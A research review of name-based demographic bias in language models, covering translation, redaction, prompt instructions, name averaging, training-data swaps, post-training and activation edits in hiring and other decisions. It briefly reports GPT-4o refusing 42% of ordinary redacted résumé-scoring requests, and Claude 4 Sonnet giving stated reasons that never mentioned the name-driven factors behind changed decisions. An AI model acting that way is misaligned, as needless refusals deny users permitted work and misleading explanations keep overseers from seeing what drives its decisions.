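A model that always picks the likelier form would call Gloria a woman from either starting point. If a woman's name is four times as common among women as among men, the model would call her a man from the first starting point and a woman from the second. It would call a Chinese woman whose name becomes Wei in Latin letters a man from both, although the characters might have made her gender clear. Real models may weigh evidence less carefully, but the example shows how a change of script and a masculine default could together cause an error that neither would cause alone.

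*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025) tested whether translation systems are uncertain about a person's gender when the source sentence leaves it unclear. It compared sentences containing "she" or "he", where a good system should be confident, with otherwise identical sentences containing "they", where it should be uncertain. Systems that translated the clear sentences accurately were not always uncertain about the ambiguous ones. The study tested conventional translation systems, so the result may not hold for language models.

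Translation into English causes a different problem when the original language uses one pronoun for both "he" and "she". Zahraei and Emami (2025) built 3,950 test cases in languages such as Indonesian, Finnish and Turkish for *Translate With Care*. In one Indonesian case, Isabella loves sports, Ali loves music, and "dia" ("he" or "she") wants to be a professional athlete. The translator has to work out that "dia" is Isabella. A 2023 version of GPT-4 got 89% of such cases right.

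In the remaining cases, the text did not make clear who the pronoun referred to. GPT-4 and Google Translate chose "he" four to six times as often as "she" in sentences about leadership and professional success. GPT-4's overall accuracy was 36%, which implies that it got only about 1% of the unresolved cases right. That figure overstates the problem, because the expected answer was "one", as in "One is helpful and kind", which few translators would write. A natural solution such as "one of them" or a repeated name would serve the reader better.

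No one appears to have published a repeat of Wang and colleagues' test on current language models with the same names in several scripts. The results would matter to any employer who has résumés translated before a model scores them. Translation might change a Thai applicant's name from Thai to Latin letters, give it an unusual spelling and introduce the wrong pronoun. To separate these effects, researchers could score four versions of each résumé, combining Thai or English text with a name in Thai or Latin letters, and then a fifth with the pronouns corrected. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo's design lacks one of the four combinations, an English prompt with a name in Thai letters.

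## Removing the name or telling the model to ignore it

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it or look inside it, so they control only the text they send and what they do with the answer. To keep a name from affecting the answer, they can delete the name (redaction), tell the model to ignore it, or submit the same request under several substitute names and average the results.

### Japanese résumés with and without names

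*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, from June 2026, tested both redaction and an instruction on the same Japanese résumés. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to convert 60 real, anonymised American résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, into the *rirekisho*, Japan's standard résumé format. They used each finance résumé to apply for finance manager and secretary jobs, and each healthcare résumé to apply for doctor and nurse jobs.

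Every application appeared under 12 men's and 12 women's first names, all with the surname Sato. The last sound and last character of a Japanese first name together strongly indicate gender, so the researchers chose names with clearly male or female endings. Haruto (陽翔) and Hina (陽菜), for example, begin with the same character but end differently. The names come from records of children born between 2008 and 2022, so the names sound rather young for doctors and finance managers. That is true for both genders, so it is unlikely to explain a gap between them.

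Five models scored the applicants from 1 to 10 under three conditions: with the name visible, with the name visible and an instruction to ignore it, and with the name redacted. That makes 60 × 2 × 24 × 5 × 3 = 43,200 requests.

When the name was visible and the prompt didn't say to ignore it, applications with women's names scored an average of 0.162 points higher than those with men's names (95% confidence interval 0.121 to 0.203), or about one extra point for every six applications. They also scored 0.141 points higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although women hold only about 11% of management positions in Japan.

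The effect size, here the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, was 0.38 for GPT-4o, 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.07 (not significant) for Llama 3.3 70B. The main analysis uses 2,976 pairs of scores, although the design should produce 7,200 in this condition. Separate results for finance (0.23) and healthcare (0.19) are similar, and their margins of error are narrow enough to suggest that they use the full set.

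The researchers instructed the models, in Japanese, to disregard the applicant's name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only the skills, experience and achievements in the résumé. The advantage for women's names fell by an estimated 0.023 points, which was not significant. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.068 points to an increase of 0.021, so the instruction could have removed two fifths of the effect at most. The effect size dropped to 0.29 for GPT-4o, 0.24 for Gemini and 0.08 for DeepSeek, but rose to 0.13 for Llama. With the instruction, all five models now significantly favoured women's names. The researchers tried only one wording.

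The researchers redacted names with OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-source model that finds personal details and replaces them with labels. Excluding GPT-4o, women's names scored 0.139 points higher than men's when the name was visible, and redaction reduced that gap by 0.135. The design guaranteed this result because only the name differed between the male and female versions, so redaction made the two prompts identical. The models still scored the identical prompts differently 17% of the time, even with the randomness setting at zero, but these differences favoured neither gender.

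Redacting the names hardly changed the scores of applications with men's names, so the models seem to have raised the scores of applications with women's names rather than lowered the scores of those with men's names.

GPT-4o refused 42% of the redacted requests, so the researchers left it out of this comparison. Each name had been replaced with a bracketed English label meaning "private person", and they attribute the refusals to a conflict between this label and GPT-4o's safety filter. That is plausible, because the label could make an ordinary application look like a request about someone's private data. But they didn't repeat the requests with another placeholder, such as the Japanese for "Applicant A", which would show whether the label was responsible.

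### Telling the model to ignore the name

Telling the model to ignore a name leaves the name in the prompt, so the model still processes it. If the instruction worked perfectly, the model would give the same answer as it would without the name.

Many of the instructions researchers test come from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). One says it is "really important" that race, gender and age not influence the decision, and longer versions repeat "really". Others say that discrimination is illegal. A more elaborate one, reprinted in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (2024), says the full profile is included only because of "a technical quirk" and asks the model to imagine a redacted version. Huijzer and Chen cite the 2023 paper as evidence that explicit instructions can reduce discrimination.

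A smaller gap between groups doesn't prove that a model has ignored the name. For example, a model might score a résumé 72 with no name, 74 with the name Emily and 70 with the name Lakisha. When told to ignore the name, it might give Emily 80 and Lakisha 79. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 1, but both scores are now further from the 72 it gave with no name.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) found this pattern when the prompt explicitly stated a person's race and gender. They gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared each answer with the answer to the same case without those details. The table shows the average distance between the two, in log-odds.

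| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted text added to the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions narrowed most of the gaps between groups, though two of them slightly increased Qwen's preference for women. But every instruction moved the answers further from the blind answers. Adding a redacted version of the text didn't help either, because the original was still in the conversation.

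These distances can exaggerate the practical change, because even a large shift in log-odds barely changes the probability of an answer that is already almost certain. The consequences also depend on how the model is used. If an employer is comparing applicants for one job, a shift that affects all of them equally is harmless. If a lender uses a fixed cut-off, the same shift could lead the model to approve applicants it would otherwise have rejected.

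Christian and Mazor got much better results by showing each model the answer that a fresh copy had given to the redacted case. Both models usually adopted that answer, and no significant group bias remained. When the models had to request that answer themselves, they often didn't. GPT-4.1, when told to ignore race and gender, consulted a copy in only 24% of cases, and a third of its requests still contained gendered pronouns. A user can get the same benefit more reliably by deleting the details that indicate race or gender and starting a new conversation.

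Other tests of instructions also give mixed results. Huijzer and Chen's best instruction reduced gaps by about 27% across English and Dutch, but *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that simple instructions failed once prompts included realistic details. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found that adding a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion to hiring prompts for older models didn't consistently reduce gender bias. However, the paper measured bias as one minus a p-value, which reflects how detectable a difference is as well as how large it is. With many thousands of answers, a gap could shrink considerably and still get the same bias score.

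They also tried asking the models for reasons, but this didn't reliably make hiring decisions fairer. With gendered names, it made the models 15% less likely to hire anyone, or 40% less likely when the prompt also contained the diversity statement.

Researchers have tested English, Dutch and Japanese instructions to ignore a name. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) tested a related method for South Asian languages, in which a model edits its own text about people with stated identities to remove bias. The study used English instructions because instructions in the local languages often led to poor or irrelevant text. An instruction that works in English may therefore fail in translation simply because the model follows it badly.

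### Clues that remain after redaction

Redaction removes the effect of the name itself, but not every difference between groups. If *f(x, ∅)* is the average output for a document *x* without a name, the remaining gap is

E[f(x, ∅) | group A] − E[f(x, ∅) | group B]

Besides real differences in qualifications, this gap can reflect details that suggest a group, such as languages, hobbies, pronouns or a women's college.

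The Japanese paper cites a study of such details, *Small Changes, Big Impact*, in which Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 100 English résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They made 4,000 versions by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. One version might mention Mandarin, while another might mention volunteering at a mosque or baking pastries.

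Models could usually identify both ethnicity and gender. The researchers measured this with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1. It ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash as the résumé contained more details:

| Details in the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
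| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Tan and colleagues also had 18 models evaluate the résumés. When a model compared each version with the original, which had none of these details, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. When it scored résumés one at a time, the share of jobs in which a group received the top score differed by 6.3 points. With eight groups, some gap would arise by chance, but the order was similar across models. Chinese men did best, while Indian and Malay applicants tended to do worst. As in the older hiring study, asking for a brief explanation didn't reliably reduce the gaps, which grew slightly on average.

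Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity, but deleting them from a résumé may not hide it. Tan and colleagues always removed languages last when testing which details models relied on, so their results don't show what the other details reveal alone. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested those other details with 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, all listing only English. Nine open models still identified the intended group 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the text was explicit, but their success ranged from 9% to 69% when it contained only subtle hints.

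Recognising an applicant's group had little effect on the scores the models gave. Chen and Xiao estimate that any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. When they forced the models to choose between two résumés, the models in one comparison chose minority applicants only 39% as often as Anglo applicants. This apparent disadvantage disappeared when ties were allowed, and seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of the pairs equal.

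Tan and colleagues did allow ties, so forced choices can't explain their gaps. But their markers were deliberately stereotypical, and their top-score measure is very sensitive to small differences. If the best résumé scores 85, one that scores 84 counts as a loss, just like one that scores 40. Both studies support the conclusion that models can often infer ethnicity from a redacted résumé, but the evidence that this harms applicants much is weaker.

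Deleting a name after a model has written the text can also leave traces of the applicant's gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, models wrote German résumés from 30 applicant profiles, using 40 different names for each profile. The researchers then deleted the names and made gendered nouns neutral, for example by changing "Beraterin" (female consultant) to "Berater". A simple classifier could still tell whether the original name was male or female. Its AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.75 for Qwen3-8B. It could barely tell whether the original name was German or Turkish.

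The main clue was the word for "specialist". The models used the neutral "Fachkraft" more often for women and forms of "Fachmann" more often for men. Neither word looks suspicious in a single résumé, so a recruiter would probably miss the pattern, but software trained on past decisions could learn it. Applicants who write their résumés with a language model can avoid the problem by leaving out their name until the text is finished.

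California uses redaction to hide race from human decision-makers. Prosecutors there must first decide whether to charge someone using a police report with names, mentions of race and descriptions of skin colour removed. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluated bc2, the redaction tool they built for this purpose, in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. Prosecutors used bc2 in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

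To estimate how much the reports still revealed about race, Walia and colleagues had a language model rate possible clues in 1,445 reports and trained a regression to predict from them whether the arrested person was non-white. Within a county, the regression's AUC was 0.821 with all the clues and 0.702 without those that the law covers. Also removing locations, hairstyles and eye colour, as bc2 does, lowered it to 0.627. Basic facts that a prosecutor has to know, such as the alleged offence, gave 0.529 on their own. If the gap between 0.702 and 0.529 is the avoidable signal that remains under the law, bc2's extra redaction removed about 43% of it. An address can also be a clue to race in a job application, and an employer rarely needs it to judge someone's skills.

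### Names that detectors miss

Software that removes names can miss some of them. Walia and colleagues tested several tools on 1,067 American police narratives and counted how many narratives still contained at least one name. The share was 71.3% for Microsoft's Presidio, 66.6% for OpenAI's Privacy Filter, 22.8% for a tool called GABRIEL with GPT-5.4, and 2.1% for bc2. The bc2 figure may be slightly too low because the researchers used the same narratives to find and correct its mistakes.

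OpenAI's filter missed no names in the Japanese résumés, but the task was much easier there than in the police reports. Each name was on a line labelled "candidate name", in both Japanese characters and Latin letters. A police report can be many pages long and mention many people, and missing one name counted as a failure.

The filter's performance also depends on the language. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it in 14 languages, not including Japanese. Across five datasets, its F1 for people's names ranged from 0.39 to 0.80. On English customer-support messages, it was 0.39 for names and 0.98 for email addresses. On names in a multilingual collection of encyclopaedic and news text, the scores were:

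| Language | F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 0.40 |
| German | 0.32 |
| Hindi | 0.27 |
| Bengali | 0.20 |
| Chinese | 0.14 |
| Portuguese | 0.07 |
| Italian | 0.05 |
| Persian | 0.04 |
| Ukrainian | 0.03 |

OpenAI designed the filter for private information, which partly explains the low scores on this kind of text. The differences between languages are more worrying. The script can't be the only cause, since Portuguese and Italian use Latin letters. The number of tokens can't be the only cause either, since Hindi needs more tokens per word than Persian. Uppala suspects that the filter's training data covers some languages poorly.

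Other detectors have similar problems. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) tested a system whose final version found 69% of personal details in Swedish text but 45% in Vietnamese. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026), one detector for medical records found up to 10% fewer identifiers when they were Spanish instead of American. Most of the detectors in that study found men's and women's names about equally often. Some names, such as May and Jordan, are hard to detect because they are also ordinary words or places. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that language models have trouble with such names too.

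Part of the name effect can remain if a filter misses some groups' names more often than others. If it removes every English name but misses 40% of Ukrainian ones, the only applicants whose names the model still sees are Ukrainian. An overall success rate of 95% could hide this problem, so evaluators should report results for each group.

Employers can avoid much of the difficulty by collecting names in a separate field of the application form and never sending that field to the model. They can then search the résumé for the name in every script the applicant writes it in, including inside email addresses.

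### Tasks that need the name

Some tasks are impossible without the name, such as finding a person's publications or checking whether two records belong to the same patient. In others, the name is needed only in the finished text. For example, a user can ask the model for a letter about "Person 1", then replace the label with the real name. If a document mentions several people, each needs a consistent label, or the model may confuse them. The bc2 tool uses labels such as "Victim 3" and keeps them the same across all the documents in a case.

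Replacing names with labels works less well in languages that mark gender. If "Gloria is the developer" becomes "Person 1 is the developer", a model translating it into German will probably choose the masculine noun. The user can solve this by stating the person's gender, which is also more reliable than having the model infer it from a name. In a hiring task, however, that would reintroduce the information that redaction was supposed to remove.

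### Averaging over substitute names

To average over names, a user replaces the real name with each of *K* substitutes, runs every version separately and takes the mean:

Ȳ(x) = [Y(x, n₁) + … + Y(x, n_K)] / K

If every applicant's résumé is run under each name on the same list and the results are averaged, the real name no longer affects the result, apart from random variation between runs. Redaction does the same with a single request, but averaging gives the model an ordinary name instead of a label, which might avoid refusals like GPT-4o's.

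Using the same list of *K* names for every applicant avoids two problems. If the user includes the applicant's real name as one of the *K* names, 1/*K* of the name effect remains. If the user draws a new random list for each applicant, the scores depend partly on luck. For example, if the scores for different names have a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over eight random names still has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

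Giving every applicant the same substitute name would also remove the effect of the real name, but the model would then score every applicant as, say, a man called Haruto. If it gives lower scores to men with nursing experience, all the nurses in the pool would lose points. Drawing the substitutes from a list with equal numbers of men's and women's names makes the result depend less on one such combination of name and experience.

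The substitutes should also be comparable with one another. *It's All in the Name* (2019), which swaps names in training text, matches men's and women's names by how common they are and how strongly they indicate gender. Matching by frequency alone could pair Taylor, a name used by both men and women, with one that is almost exclusively male. A list of names used for averaging needs the same matching, and each language and script needs its own version.

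Averaging has most of the weaknesses of redaction. The software still has to find the real name, and the other clues remain. Substituting names can also create contradictions, as when a résumé that mentions volunteering at a mosque appears under the name Emily Miller. The method suits numbers better than text, because a user can average eight salary figures but not eight paragraphs of advice. Comparing the paragraphs would at least show whether the name makes a difference.

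No published study appears to have tested averaging over names as a remedy in any language. The Japanese study produced most of the data for such a test, because every model scored every résumé under 24 names. Researchers could average those scores for each résumé and check whether the ranking of applicants matches the ranking after redaction. They could then repeat the calculation with fewer names to find out how many an employer would need.

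## Changing the model: training and internal edits

Developers can also reduce name effects by changing the model instead of the text it receives. They can alter its training text, adjust its behaviour in post-training, or edit its internal vectors while it runs. These methods require access to the model's internals, so they are mainly for developers and people who run open models.

### Swapping names in the training text

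If a corpus mentions executives called James more often than executives called Mary, a model trained on it will learn the difference. Counterfactual data augmentation evens out such contexts. In the original 2018 version, researchers copied the whole corpus, swapped gendered words in the copy and trained the model on both. An improved version left pronouns unchanged when they referred to a named person, to avoid errors such as calling Queen Elizabeth "he".

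*It's All in the Name*, from 2019, showed that leaving pronouns unchanged when they refer to a named person could reinforce stereotypes. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and then refers to him as "he", the copy meant to swap the genders is identical to the original, so the model trains on the stereotype twice. The researchers therefore swapped names too, pairing the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender in US records by frequency and strength of gender association. They used name-recognition software to distinguish Rose the person from the flower.

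They also replaced text instead of copying it, swapping all the names and gendered words in a document with a probability of one half. If James appears near "executive" *a* times and Mary *b* times, each name is then expected to appear there

(a + b)/2

times. With invented counts of 900 and 100, both names end up with about 500.

The researchers tested swapping on word embeddings. They measured how cleanly the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations still separated into a male and a female cluster. The separation fell by 58% in a news corpus and 39% in Wikipedia. However, in Wikipedia, a classifier could still identify a formerly biased word's original gender association 88.9% of the time. In a test of whether men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words, the effect size in the news corpus fell only from 1.74 to 1.45.

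The paper suggests using the same method for race, but finding pairs would be harder because many Black women's names are too rare in text to match with white names of similar frequency. The swap probably also has to happen before pre-training, since balancing the names later, as An and Rudinger did with BERT, didn't remove the differences between groups. For a large current model, that would mean retraining from scratch.

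### Languages with grammatical agreement

In English, a name swap usually requires changing only the name and a few words such as "he" and "his". In Spanish, "Carlos es un ingeniero experto" (Carlos is a skilled engineer) has to become "María es una ingeniera experta", with three changes besides the name. In Hebrew, verbs can change as well.

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, automated these changes. Their software analyses the grammar of a sentence, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words have to change, and writes the new forms. To decide which words to change, it looks for the most probable combination of grammatical tags:

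P(tags) ∝ Π φ(m_i) × ψ(m_i, m_j)

Here *m_i* is the tag of word *i*, such as "feminine singular", and *j* is the word it depends on. The factor *ψ* is high when the tags of the two words fit together, and *φ* is higher when a word is left as it was.

Apart from the deliberately changed noun, the software produced the right form for 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, but it missed about a quarter of the necessary changes in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew. In a sentence about a man who is "un ingeniero y escritor" (an engineer and writer), it might change "ingeniero" but not "escritor", because it doesn't detect that both words describe the same person. Swapping a name requires making such links, since the name can determine the form of an adjective several sentences later.

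Even with these errors, training small language models on the altered text reduced gender stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. Zmigrod and colleagues measured stereotyping with phrases such as "el ingeniero bueno" and "la ingeniera buena" (the good engineer), so the result is about nouns, not personal names.

Swapping names of the same gender, such as a German man's name for a Turkish man's, avoids most of these problems, but some languages add others. In Russian, for example, names take different endings depending on their role in the sentence.

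*Multiple-Debias* (2026) applied counterfactual augmentation to Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Japanese, German and Spanish. It machine-translated an English list of sensitive terms, then swapped pairs such as "Jewish" and "Christian". Names can't be translated this way, so each language needs its own name pairs, chosen from local records.

### What post-training can remove

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the other.

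Preference training works well against stereotypes that are visible in a single answer, because a rater can reject them. But a name effect is a difference between answers to two prompts. If a model recommends a salary of $90,000 for Emily and $88,000 for Lakisha, both figures look reasonable, and a rater who compares two answers about Lakisha does not see the answer about Emily. Unless developers compare answers across names, preference training cannot directly penalise the gap. OpenAI found that harmful stereotypes were much rarer after reinforcement learning, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning also reduces small numerical gaps.

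*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) is the best test on names. The researchers compared ten open models before and after post-training, in 76 occupations. Each model repeatedly chose which of two applicants to interview, while the researchers changed one applicant's name and graduation year and alternated the order of the two applicants. They used 500 names for each combination of two races and two genders, and made 121,600 requests per model.

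Post-training raised the callback rate for Black names relative to white ones by about 1.5 percentage points, and for women's names relative to men's by 1.1. A few models account for most of this:

| Model | Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Black names relative to white | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Granite 4 | Black names relative to white | −6.5 | +1.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | Women's names relative to men's | +3.3 | +9.8 |

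The average change is close to zero for race when excluding Gemma and Granite, and 0.5 points for gender when excluding Nemotron. Post-training can therefore nearly eliminate a large name effect, as it did in Gemma, but it can also increase one.

It also made the models 3.6 points less likely to choose older applicants, with a drop in eight of the ten. The researchers signalled age through the graduation year, so this isn't a name effect, but it shows that a developer who checks only race and gender could miss a new bias. In the Olmo models, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, Bone and colleagues traced the age bias to supervised fine-tuning, the stage that most improved the models' ability to pick qualified applicants.

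### Whether post-training reverses a bias

Gao and colleagues suspected that developers had overcorrected an older preference for white and male applicants. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) raises the same possibility, because all 22 gender biases it detected across six models and three tasks favoured women. It acknowledges that its hiring task covered only software engineers and that it didn't compare the models with versions from before post-training.

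Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, made that comparison with ten pairs of models. The résumés in the study stated gender, race and disability outright, so the results concern explicit labels, not names. Post-training increased the advantage of female applicants by 396%, the advantage of Black applicants by 413%, and the penalty for disabled applicants by 152%.

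These percentages are large partly because the starting values were small. The reported changes imply that the odds of being chosen were about 3% higher for women than for men before post-training and about 13% higher afterwards. For Black applicants, the advantage grew from about 2% to 10%. On average, then, post-training amplified a slight preference that the models already had for both groups.

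Before post-training, the models also barely responded to qualifications. Post-training raised the weight of each qualification by 235% to 352%, almost as much as it raised the weight of gender and race. Relative to qualifications, being female then counted only about 1.1 to 1.5 times as much as before. Much of the apparent amplification comes from the models starting to respond to the content of the applications.

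Changing the average also doesn't remove stereotypes about particular jobs. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examined the gender models give story characters when the prompt doesn't state one. Compared with the base model, the odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning, but the occupational stereotypes persisted. If a base model made 10% of its mechanics and 60% of its teachers women (invented figures), multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise those shares to 26% and 82%, so teachers would still be women far more often than mechanics. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) similarly found that instruction tuning raised models' expertise scores but mostly left the order of demographic groups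 unchanged.

Post-training may also affect names and ambiguous words differently. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), a model had to pair "black" and "white" with positive and negative words. It paired "black" with the negative words 64.1% of the time before post-training and 91.4% afterwards, where 50% would be neutral. When the prompts included racially distinctive names, the rate after post-training was 38.5%. The paper suggests that the model treated the words as colours when nothing else indicated race, so its training against racial bias had no effect. A name can make the racial meaning clear enough for that training to apply.

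### Neutralising a direction

An internal edit changes a model's vectors, called activations, while it processes a prompt. It is meant to make the model unable to use the group a name suggests, regardless of the instructions. Karvonen and Marks applied such edits for race and gender in four open models.

The researchers used short, artificial decision scenarios in which names and pronouns signalled the person's group. For each layer, they calculated the average vector for each group, *r₊* and *r₋*, and subtracted one from the other. They then divided each coordinate of the difference by its standard deviation and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction *u* along which the groups tend to differ.

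The simplest edit removes a vector's component along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u)u

Early tests showed that this could leave some models unable to give a valid answer. The researchers therefore moved the component to a neutral value, *b*, halfway between the two groups:

b = (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)/2

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

In an invented example with two dimensions, the groups' average vectors are (8, 9) and (2, 1), and the standard deviations are equal, so *u* is (0.6, 0.8). The averages have components of 12 and 2 along *u*, so *b* is 7. The table shows the same applicant under two names.

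| Name | Original vector | Component along u | After removing the component | After moving it to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | (9, 7) | 11 | (2.4, −1.8) | (6.6, 3.8) |
| Lakisha | (3, −1) | 1 | (2.4, −1.8) | (6.6, 3.8) |

Both edits make the two vectors identical. But removing the component sets it to 0, which is outside the range between the two group averages, so later layers receive a vector unlike those they normally process. Setting the component to the midpoint gives it a more typical value.

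The edit removes differences only along *u*. If Lakisha's vector were (3.8, −1.6), its component along *u* would still be 1, and the edit would turn it into (7.4, 3.2). The two names would still be a distance of 1 apart, and the model could use that difference. Dividing by the standard deviations can also tilt *u* away from the line between the group averages, and then even the averages would still differ after the edit.

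Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to every token in every layer, for race and gender at once.

### What the edit did in hiring

They tested it on real résumés for information technology jobs, changing the names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, the four open models showed race gaps of less than 2 percentage points. They then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers could test but not edit, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

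Across all the realistic prompts, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Deleting the language about diversity from Meta's page made little difference. Asking the models for reasons removed the gap at first, but the gap returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants.

Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the name effect, because they never mentioned race or gender, even in 63 cases where changing the name and pronouns changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. For one résumé, Claude accepted Tamika Williams, saying her government experience was transferable, but rejected Todd Baker, saying in part that the same experience might not suit a technology company.

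After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced gaps between résumés without names that mentioned historically Black colleges, such as Howard and Morehouse, and those that mentioned mostly white ones, such as Georgetown and Emory. Redacting names would have left these clues in place. The direction used in the edit came from names, so the models apparently represent race similarly whether they infer it from a name or a college.

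The table shows the cost. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the acceptance rates are for realistic hiring prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Acceptance before | Acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

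With simple prompts, where the models had little bias to correct, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the table mainly to correcting bias. Bias correction can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma 3 12B. Even if the edit had closed race and gender gaps of 12 points each entirely by raising the lower groups, the average would have risen by only 12 points. The edit probably also made this model more lenient towards everyone.

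The experiment covered only two races and two genders, and its prompts contained no detailed job descriptions. The edit is still the best-supported remedy for someone who runs an open model and can't rely on redaction, provided they check its effect on acceptance rates as well as on the gaps.

### Whether a direction works in another task

The edit is more useful if a developer can find the direction once and apply it everywhere. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested this on two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models decided on university admissions and job offers from short profiles, each with a White, Black, Latino or Asian name.

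Instead of one direction, they looked for a larger part of the vector, called a subspace, that carries race. For a target applicant *t* and another applicant *s*, they replaced the target's vector *H(t)* with

H′ = P⊥H(t) + P H(s)

where *P* keeps only the part of a vector inside the subspace, and *P⊥* keeps the rest. They trained the subspace so that this replacement would have the same effect on the decision as giving the target the other applicant's name. It did so in up to 85% of cases for Gemma and 72% for Llama.

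To reduce bias, the researchers set every applicant's value in the subspace to the average. To measure bias, they took each profile, kept the qualifications the same, and calculated the standard deviation of the decision across the four races. They then averaged this over profiles and multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means that race never changed a decision, and the maximum is 50. The table gives Gemma's results in four settings, all using the subspace from admissions profiles written as running text with names.

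| Setting | Bias before | Bias after | Acceptance before | Acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same admissions task | 13.5 | 5.8 | 55% | 60% |
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 66% | 70% |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 41% | 4% |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 | 54% | 74% |

The subspace worked in hiring. With a bulleted list, the low bias score is misleading, because the edited model treated the races alike only by rejecting almost everyone. When race was stated outright, replacing the whole vector with an average reduced the bias score about as much, even though this also removed the qualifications. So the improvement is not good evidence that the subspace captured race in that setting. In Llama, the subspace didn't transfer usefully to any of the other settings.

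The direction of Gemma's bias also depended on whether race was indicated by names or by explicit labels. When only names indicated race, Gemma admitted 62% of White applicants, the highest rate of any group, but when the profile stated race, it admitted 19% of them, by far the lowest rate. Lowering the admission rate for White applicants to correct the bias with names would therefore have made the bias with labels worse.

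Nguyen and Tan conclude that race representations are specific to the task, while Karvonen and Marks found that a direction derived from artificial scenarios worked on real résumés. Karvonen and Marks used much larger models and applied their edit to every layer and token, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the end of the prompt. Either difference could explain the better transfer. A developer should test the edit on the exact prompt format that will be used in deployment.

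### From one language to another

Most of this work is in English, so a remedy that works only in English would leave other users with the original bias. *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2023) tested five ways to reduce bias in mBERT, an early multilingual model, in English, French, German and Dutch. It applied each method in one language and measured bias in all four, using pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotypical than the other. The best method, which removes directions linked to gender, race or religion from the model's representations, reduced bias by 13% on average. Counterfactual data augmentation had almost no overall effect.

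Corrections made in another language sometimes worked better than same-language corrections, which could overshoot and reverse the bias. When Reusens and colleagues applied the best method in English, the average distance from a neutral score fell from 17.7 to 15.1 points in Dutch but rose from 6.1 to 7.8 in English, where it was already small.

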